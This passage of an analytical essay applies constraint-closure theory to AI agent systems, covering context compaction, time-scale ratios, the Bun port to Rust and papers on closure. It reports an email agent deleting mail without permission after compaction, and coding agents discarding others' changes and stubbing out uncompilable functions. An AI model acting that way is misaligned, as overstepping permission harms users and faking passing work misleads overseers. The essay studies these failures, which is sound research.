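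While the model writes the summary, the old context affects the summary but does not change, so it is a constraint on the writing. The agent code then discards the old context. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything missing from the summary can no longer reach the model in later steps of the session, unless the agent can find it again elsewhere, such as in a file.

The summary then constrains the work that follows until the next compaction. *RECAP* (2026) explains that the model then summarises the earlier summary together with everything that came after it. A run with three compactions has four stretches, and each summary lasts for only one of them. A system prompt can last for all four because the agent code keeps its own copy and restores it each time. An instruction that a user typed during the conversation usually survives only if each summary repeats it.

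Salle and colleagues counted how many instructions remained in an agent's successive summaries. In one of their benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. The first message tells it not to copy the original program, base its work on it or use the internet. On average, 0.92 of these three instructions were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked the model to keep such instructions.

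Instructions disappear more slowly than the loss in the first summary would predict. If each instruction had a 31% chance of disappearing at every compaction, about 2.9 of the three would be gone by the tenth. The loss is probably slower partly because the models differ so much. A typical summary by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three instructions, while one by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked only 0.51, so the average combines runs that lose nearly everything at once with runs that lose little.

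Models drop some kinds of instruction more often than others. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They argue that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a record of what it should not do. The agent can also recover much of what it was told to build from the files it has already written.

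This may be why compaction hurt the agents' scores so little. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, starting compaction at 160,000 tokens rather than 380,000 made no measurable difference. Saving the full conversation to a file, where the agent could look up anything missing, did not improve the scores either. But the scores mostly measure whether the program works, not whether the agent obeyed the rules while writing it. Some agents did break the rules, but they began before the first compaction, so missing instructions cannot have started it.

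An experiment with an email inbox gives clearer evidence that losing an instruction matters. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on the model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message prompted it to continue but didn't give it permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

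The summary had kept the instruction in 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of these (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Wang and colleagues also reran the sessions from the same summaries and inbox, but restated the instruction in the user's next message. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Since little else differed, this is a good test of condition I, and it shows that the instruction was a constraint on what the agent did next.

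To prevent the loss, Wang and colleagues extract the user's instructions separately and attach them to each summary. In their main tests, ordinary summaries kept 17% of instructions on average, while this method kept over 90%. The text of an instruction can then outlast the context in which the user first gave it, much as a cell maintains its supply of an enzyme by making new copies. This does not guarantee that the agent will follow the instruction. Even with the instruction restated, the agent deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions.

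## Whether the time scales stay apart in a whole agent system

The parts of an agent system change at very different rates. A summary lasts until the next compaction, an instruction file often goes about a day between edits, and frozen weights can last for months. Whether one can treat a part as fixed depends on how this compares with the time scale of the process it acts on. A simple measure is the ratio

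r = τ/T

where τ is the time scale of the process and T is the time over which the constraint changes. The smaller r is, the better the separation. Montévil and Mossio allow approximations that someone can justify, but they don't say how small such a ratio would have to be.

T is different from the time it takes to make the constraint. An agent can write a note in two minutes and then leave it unchanged for a month. If the note guides a one-hour run, that is fast dependence, because writing the note took less time than the run does. But r is only about 0.001, because the note rarely changes.

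### A heater with a slipping dial

Suppose a heater warms a room towards the temperature on its dial. A boiler supplies the heat and the dial only directs it, so the dial is a constraint as long as it stays where it is. But this dial is worn and slowly slips back towards zero. Let x be how much warmer the room is than the outdoors, and let y be the dial's setting on the same scale:

dx/dt = (y − x)/τ

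dy/dt = −y/T

The room starts at the outdoor temperature, the dial starts at 20 degrees, and τ is 10 minutes. If the dial never moved, the room would be 20(1 − e^(−3)) = 19.00 degrees warmer than the outdoors after half an hour. With the slipping dial, the exact answer is

x(t) = 20/(1 − r) · (e^(−t/T) − e^(−t/τ))

or 20 · (t/τ) · e^(−t/τ) when r is exactly 1.

| T | r | Prediction with a fixed dial | Actual value after 30 minutes |
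|---|---|---|---|
| about a week | 0.001 | 19.00 degrees | 18.96 degrees |
| 100 minutes | 0.1 | 19.00 degrees | 15.36 degrees |
| 10 minutes | 1 | 19.00 degrees | 2.99 degrees |

At a ratio of 0.001, treating the dial as fixed causes an error of about 0.2%. At 0.1 the prediction is 24% too high, and at 1 it is more than six times too high. No sharp line separates these cases, so the acceptable ratio depends on how much error one will tolerate.

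Even the dial that takes a week to slip is a constraint only on each ten-minute adjustment, not on the whole week of heating. The room's temperature is always close to the dial's current setting, but it falls a great deal over the week because the setting slips.

Files and weights stay exactly the same until they change all at once, so for them T is the average time between changes, and r is the average number of changes during one process. If the changes come at random, the chance of at least one during a process is 1 − e^(−r), which is 0.1% when r is 0.001 and 63% when r is 1. A small ratio therefore means that changes are rare, whereas for the dial it means that they are small. A file with a ratio of 0.001 stays identical throughout about 999 of every 1,000 processes, but may become completely different halfway through the other one.

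### From one token to a new model

The following table gives r for a system in which several agents work on one software project. The times for a token, a tool call and an ordinary run are assumptions, but the 11-day project is one that Jarred Sumner, the creator of the program Bun, carried out in May 2026.

| What happens | Time between changes | One token (20 ms) | One tool call (5 s) | One run (1 hour) | Long project (11 days) |
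|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory write, to a shared note | 30 minutes | below 0.0001 | 0.003 | 2 | 528 |
| Prompt edit, to an instruction file | 23.8 hours | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.04 | 11 |
| Release of new agent code | 1 week | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.006 | 1.6 |
| Model replacement, ordinary | 90 days | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| Model replacement, continual retraining | 5 hours | below 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.2 | 53 |

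The 23.8 hours is the median from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, the five hours is Cursor's interval for Composer, and the 90 days is a rough figure based on Jain. The half hour between memory writes and the week between code releases are guesses, and teams surely differ a lot on both.

The same instruction file is effectively fixed while the model writes a token, changes during at most about 4% of one-hour runs, and changes about 11 times in 11 days. Whether the file is well separated therefore depends on which process it is compared with. Everything in the table is well separated from the writing of a token. Over 11 days, only ordinary model weights come close to being well separated, and even they would change during about one project in eight if the project always moved to the newest model.

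A high ratio is a reason to look more closely at the changes, but it doesn't show whether something is a constraint, because the ratio also includes edits to features that don't affect the process.

### Eleven days of porting Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, and Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude Code to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent.

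The original had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. Sumner used about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one agent wrote or fixed code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At the busiest times, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. The port therefore consisted of many runs, but it was also a single process, with the Zig program as A, the working Rust program as B, and a τ of 11 days.

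The agents produced 690 million tokens, or about 726 a second on average. At 20 milliseconds per token, 14 or 15 agents writing without stopping would produce tokens at that rate. Up to 64 were active, so they probably spent a lot of the time waiting. Some tool calls also took much longer than the five seconds in the table, because one slow text search could freeze the machine's disk for minutes.

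The test suite was a constraint on the whole port. It makes over a million checks, it is written in TypeScript and so doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in, and nobody skipped or deleted a test. The workflows' instructions, however, changed during the port. About two minutes after the agents started on the full set of files, they were interfering with each other's work. One ran a command that sets unsaved changes aside, and another ran one that discards them. Sumner had Claude add an instruction against such commands. Later, agents began replacing functions that would not compile with empty ones, and justifying other workarounds in long comments. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and he reports that both habits stopped within a few hours. Because the instructions kept changing, each version could constrain the work on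 a single file but not the whole port.

The code the agents shared changed even faster. They made 6,502 commits, one every 2.4 minutes on average and one every five seconds in the busiest hour. This is a problem for an agent fixing a compiler error, because the error may depend on a file that another agent is editing.

Sumner's solution was to keep part of the system fixed. The workflow ran the compiler's check once at the start of each round, when there were about 16,000 errors to fix, and saved the results to a file. The agents worked from this list without running the check again, so it stayed the same while the code changed, although it must have become less accurate as the round went on. Giving every agent its own copy of the project would have separated them better, but the disk was too small, so groups of 16 shared four copies. Engineers can therefore create separation where it doesn't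 exist, but doing so requires working from outdated information or using more storage.

### Ordering a model's parts by how often they change

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes machine-learning models in terms of time scales. It defines a part's update frequency as the number of times the part changes per unit of time, where the unit is one update step on one piece of data. It then sorts the parts into levels, from fastest to slowest. If two parts change equally often but one has to be computed before the other, the one computed first counts as faster.

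In an ordinary language model, the feed-forward weights have a frequency of 0 once training ends. Attention has a frequency of infinity, presumably because the model computes it afresh from the context instead of updating a stored result. Behrouz and colleagues compare the model to a person with amnesia who remembers the distant past and the present moment but can't form new memories.

One of their examples supports the idea that a part's role depends on its timing. A simple feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Suppose that an engineer replaces this matrix with a memory M that changes with every token:

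M_t = M_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Here k_t and v_t are the token's key and value. The layer still multiplies its input by a matrix, except that the matrix now changes at every token instead of staying the same for the whole text. This makes the matrix part of what the process transforms, rather than a constraint on the processing of the whole text. The layer's starting matrix, which is set during training, can still be a constraint.

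Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, propose filling the gap between the two extremes with memory modules that update at different rates. They report that Hope, a model built this way, predicted text better than a standard transformer and other recent designs.

This approach lacks the most important part of a test for closure, which is whether the parts depend on one another. Behrouz and colleagues state that their definition of a nested system does not specify this. Two systems could have the same levels even if the parts of one produce each other and the parts of the other come from a factory. The paper discusses how information passes between levels, but most of its examples are of influence, where one part's output is another's input.

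Their account of training comes closer to mutual production. The weights determine the gradients, the gradients accumulate in a running average called the momentum, and the momentum determines the next weights. But the weights and the momentum both change at every step, and Montévil and Mossio leave out the case of equal speeds. The update frequency also doesn't measure the size of a change, so a tiny adjustment to the weights counts as much as a complete replacement.

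### Whether rewriting rules out closure

Since agents edit their own notes, tools and instructions, one might argue as follows:

1. Closure needs constraints that stay the same.
2. Agents rewrite their constraints while they work.
3. Therefore, agent systems cannot be closed.

The first premise is true only if "stay the same" means staying the same while the process that the constraint channels is happening. An enzyme only has to last through each reaction and can decay afterwards. Montévil and Mossio hold that the constraints in organisms are inherently unstable over long periods, and that closure keeps them stable enough to channel processes.

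The second premise is true of some parts of an agent system but not others. During the Bun port, agents rewrote the workflow instructions but left the tests in place, and no run changes frozen weights. The phrase "while they work" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the whole time the system is active or to a single use of one part. A cell replaces its ribosomes while it is alive, but it doesn't rebuild a ribosome while that ribosome is making a protein. Similarly, an agent can rewrite a note several times in a week without ever changing it during a run that relies on it.

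The conclusion follows only if every part that agents produce changes during the process it channels. That may be true of some systems, but one would have to show it for each pair of part and process.

A small example suggests that it need not be true. Suppose an agent has a script that starts the programs a project needs and runs the project's tests. The agent spends an hour using the script to find out which programs cause trouble, and writes the results in a note. When the project changes, another agent spends five minutes using the note to rewrite the script. The script doesn't change during the hour in which it helps to produce the note, nor does the note change during the five minutes in which it helps to produce the new script. One dependence is slow and the other fast, as every closed loop requires. The weights and the agent code are not part of the loop, but a closed system can rely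 on constraints from outside.

This loop would satisfy the definition only if the new script can count as the same constraint as the old one. A cell's new enzyme molecules do the same job as the ones they replace. Similarly, a new script that still starts the programs and runs the tests has renewed the old one. But if each version served a different purpose, the scripts and notes would form a chain that never returns to its starting point, like the tokens in a context.

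The Bun port looks like a real loop of this kind, because later agents run on software that earlier agents made. Agents running on the Zig version of Bun produced the Rust version, and Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 17, 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked this from outside by searching the installed Claude Code program for the names of Rust source files, and found 563 of them.

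However, the change of Bun also works as a replacement test, and its result counts against closure. Sumner reports that Claude Code's typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Bun constrains how quickly the program starts. But if swapping the versions doesn't change the text that agents produce, the features that differ between them don't help to produce the agents' notes or code. Bun as a whole still matters, because an agent couldn't run without some program of this kind. The agents' contributions in May seem to have made little difference to what later agents write.

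### Separation without closure

Clean separation of time scales also doesn't show that a system is closed. For example, if an agent has frozen weights, fixed code, a fixed system prompt and no memory store, only the context and the project change during a one-hour run, so every ratio is close to zero and every constraint is perfectly conserved. But no run helps produce the weights, the code or the prompt. Each has the same position as C5 in Montévil and Mossio's network, which helps produce something in the system but depends on nothing there.

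A ratio near zero can even be a warning sign, because a part that the agents never change may come entirely from outside. But the agents may also have made it once and made it well, like the plaster cast. The ratio is the same in both cases, so we have to find out how the part was produced.

Unlike frozen weights, Composer's weights depend partly on earlier runs. With five hours between updates, a one-hour run takes up 0.2 of the interval, a ratio about 400 times as high as for a model that stays in use for 90 days. The system's constraints are therefore somewhat more dependent on each other, but its time scales are less separate.

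### Two verdicts on language models

Two recent papers seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether language models have anything like closure. In *Autocatalytic Constraint Closure as an Organizational Principle for Machine Consciousness*, Vieira and Gabora (2026) argue that a temporary form of closure may occur when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. They are interested in closure because they think consciousness may require it.

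They use a theory of self-sustaining chemistry that developed from Kauffman's work. It starts with a food set, the substances that the surroundings supply. A set of reactions is a RAF (short for "reflexively autocatalytic and foodset-derived") if it meets two conditions:

- every reaction has at least one catalyst that is in the food set or that a reaction in the set produces;
- the reactions can build everything they need from the food set.

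Vieira and Gabora treat the vectors inside a language model as the substances. A step of attention is a reaction in which the query is the catalyst, the values are the ingredients and the updated vector is the product. The examples in a prompt are food, and its instructions are further catalysts. On this view, a prompt sets off a small RAF that dissolves when the prompt changes. They say a system achieves constraint closure when it contains a RAF.

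This definition is much easier to satisfy than Montévil and Mossio's. Suppose the food set contains a, b and c, and c catalyses a reaction that turns a and b into d. This single reaction is already a RAF, because its catalyst and ingredients are all in the food set. But d does nothing, and no reaction made c. Vieira and Gabora also describe closure as a network in which each representation helps to construct others. That is closer to mutual dependence, but their formal conditions don't guarantee such a network.

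The definition of a RAF also sets no condition on time scales. A query lasts for one step of attention, and the model computes a new one for the next token, whereas the keys and values of earlier tokens stay in the cache. Whether any of these vectors are constraints depends on how long they last compared with the operations they affect.

A more basic problem would remain even with a time-scale condition. The vectors in an ordinary language model, like the tokens of a context, form a chain without a loop, because later ones never help produce earlier ones.

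Vieira and Gabora's experiments can't settle the question, because they are presented as illustrations and none of them tests learning from a prompt. One simulates 20 elements, three of them food, and 50 possible reactions. The largest RAF grows suddenly when the chance that an element catalyses a reaction passes about 0.13. Another shows that attention becomes more focused as a small two-layer model trains.

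*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that an autonomous agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms, and be the source of its interactions with the world. It denies that a language model meets the first condition. A bacterium meets it because its metabolism produces both its parts and the membrane around them. A trained model doesn't, because answering a prompt leaves no trace inside it, apart from the text that goes back in as context.

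This is correct for frozen weights, for the reason the definition of dependence would give. It is less clear for training. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and people then train it on the revised answers. As with SEAL, the old weights help produce the text that shapes the new ones. But people write the principles and run the training, so the model at most contributes to producing itself.

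The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because one is about vectors that last for a single context and the other is mainly about weights that last for months. Vieira and Gabora agree that current models have no closure that persists from one context to the next. Neither paper examines in detail the scripts and notes that agents write in one run and use in another, although these seem the most likely place to find mutual dependence. Barandiaran and Almendros come close when they compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs. His earlier actions produced the notes, and the notes constrain what he does next. But an agent's notes don't produce the weights, just as his notes didn't produce his brain.

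### Holding one part fixed

Comparing a file before and after a run reveals whether it changed, but not whether the change mattered. An experiment could find out by holding the file fixed in some runs and letting it change in matched ones. Take a shared note on how to run a project's tests, and a task that lasts six hours. The experimenters would run the task in three versions:

1. The note stays as it was at the start.
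2. Agents can edit the note as usual.
3. The note stays fixed from the start in the form it had at the end of a matching run of version 2.

Every run would start with the same weights, agent code, instruction file and project state. In the first and third versions, agents could write their edits to a separate file that nothing reads, so they would still spend the same effort on editing. The experimenters would also choose B in advance, such as whether the finished code passes a hidden set of tests, and decide how large a difference to ignore.

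If the first two versions give nearly the same results, one can treat the note as fixed over six hours even though its text changes. If editing helps and the third version does as well as the second, the agents benefited from the better information in the final note and didn't need the note to change during the run. If the third version does worse than the second, the agents probably needed different versions of the note at different times, and no single version of the note was a constraint on the whole run.

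Agents' results vary even when nothing changes, so the experiment would need many runs. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of d between two success rates near p, each version needs roughly

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

runs. For a success rate of 50% and a difference of 10 percentage points, n is 400. At that number, three versions of the whole Bun port would cost about $198 million, since Sumner puts a single port at around $165,000. It would be cheaper to divide the 1,448 files of one port at random into two groups, and fix the translation guide for one group only. But this would test the guide only over the time it takes to translate a file, and the results for different files would not be fully independent.

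Sumner's own change to the reviewers' instructions is a much weaker test. The agents stopped writing empty functions after he made it, but he had no matched run without the change, and the remaining errors may have been of a different kind by then anyway.

The experimenters could also vary the length of the task. If agents change the note every half hour, r is 1/3 for a ten-minute task, 2 for a one-hour task and 12 for a six-hour task. The difference between a fixed note and a changing one should grow with r. If there is still no difference when r is 12, the edits probably don't affect the features of the note that matter.

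All of this tests conservation. To test dependence, the experimenters would have to stop agents from writing the note in earlier runs and check whether later runs get the same information anyway. If a programmer would have added the same line to the instruction file, the system didn't need its agents to produce it.
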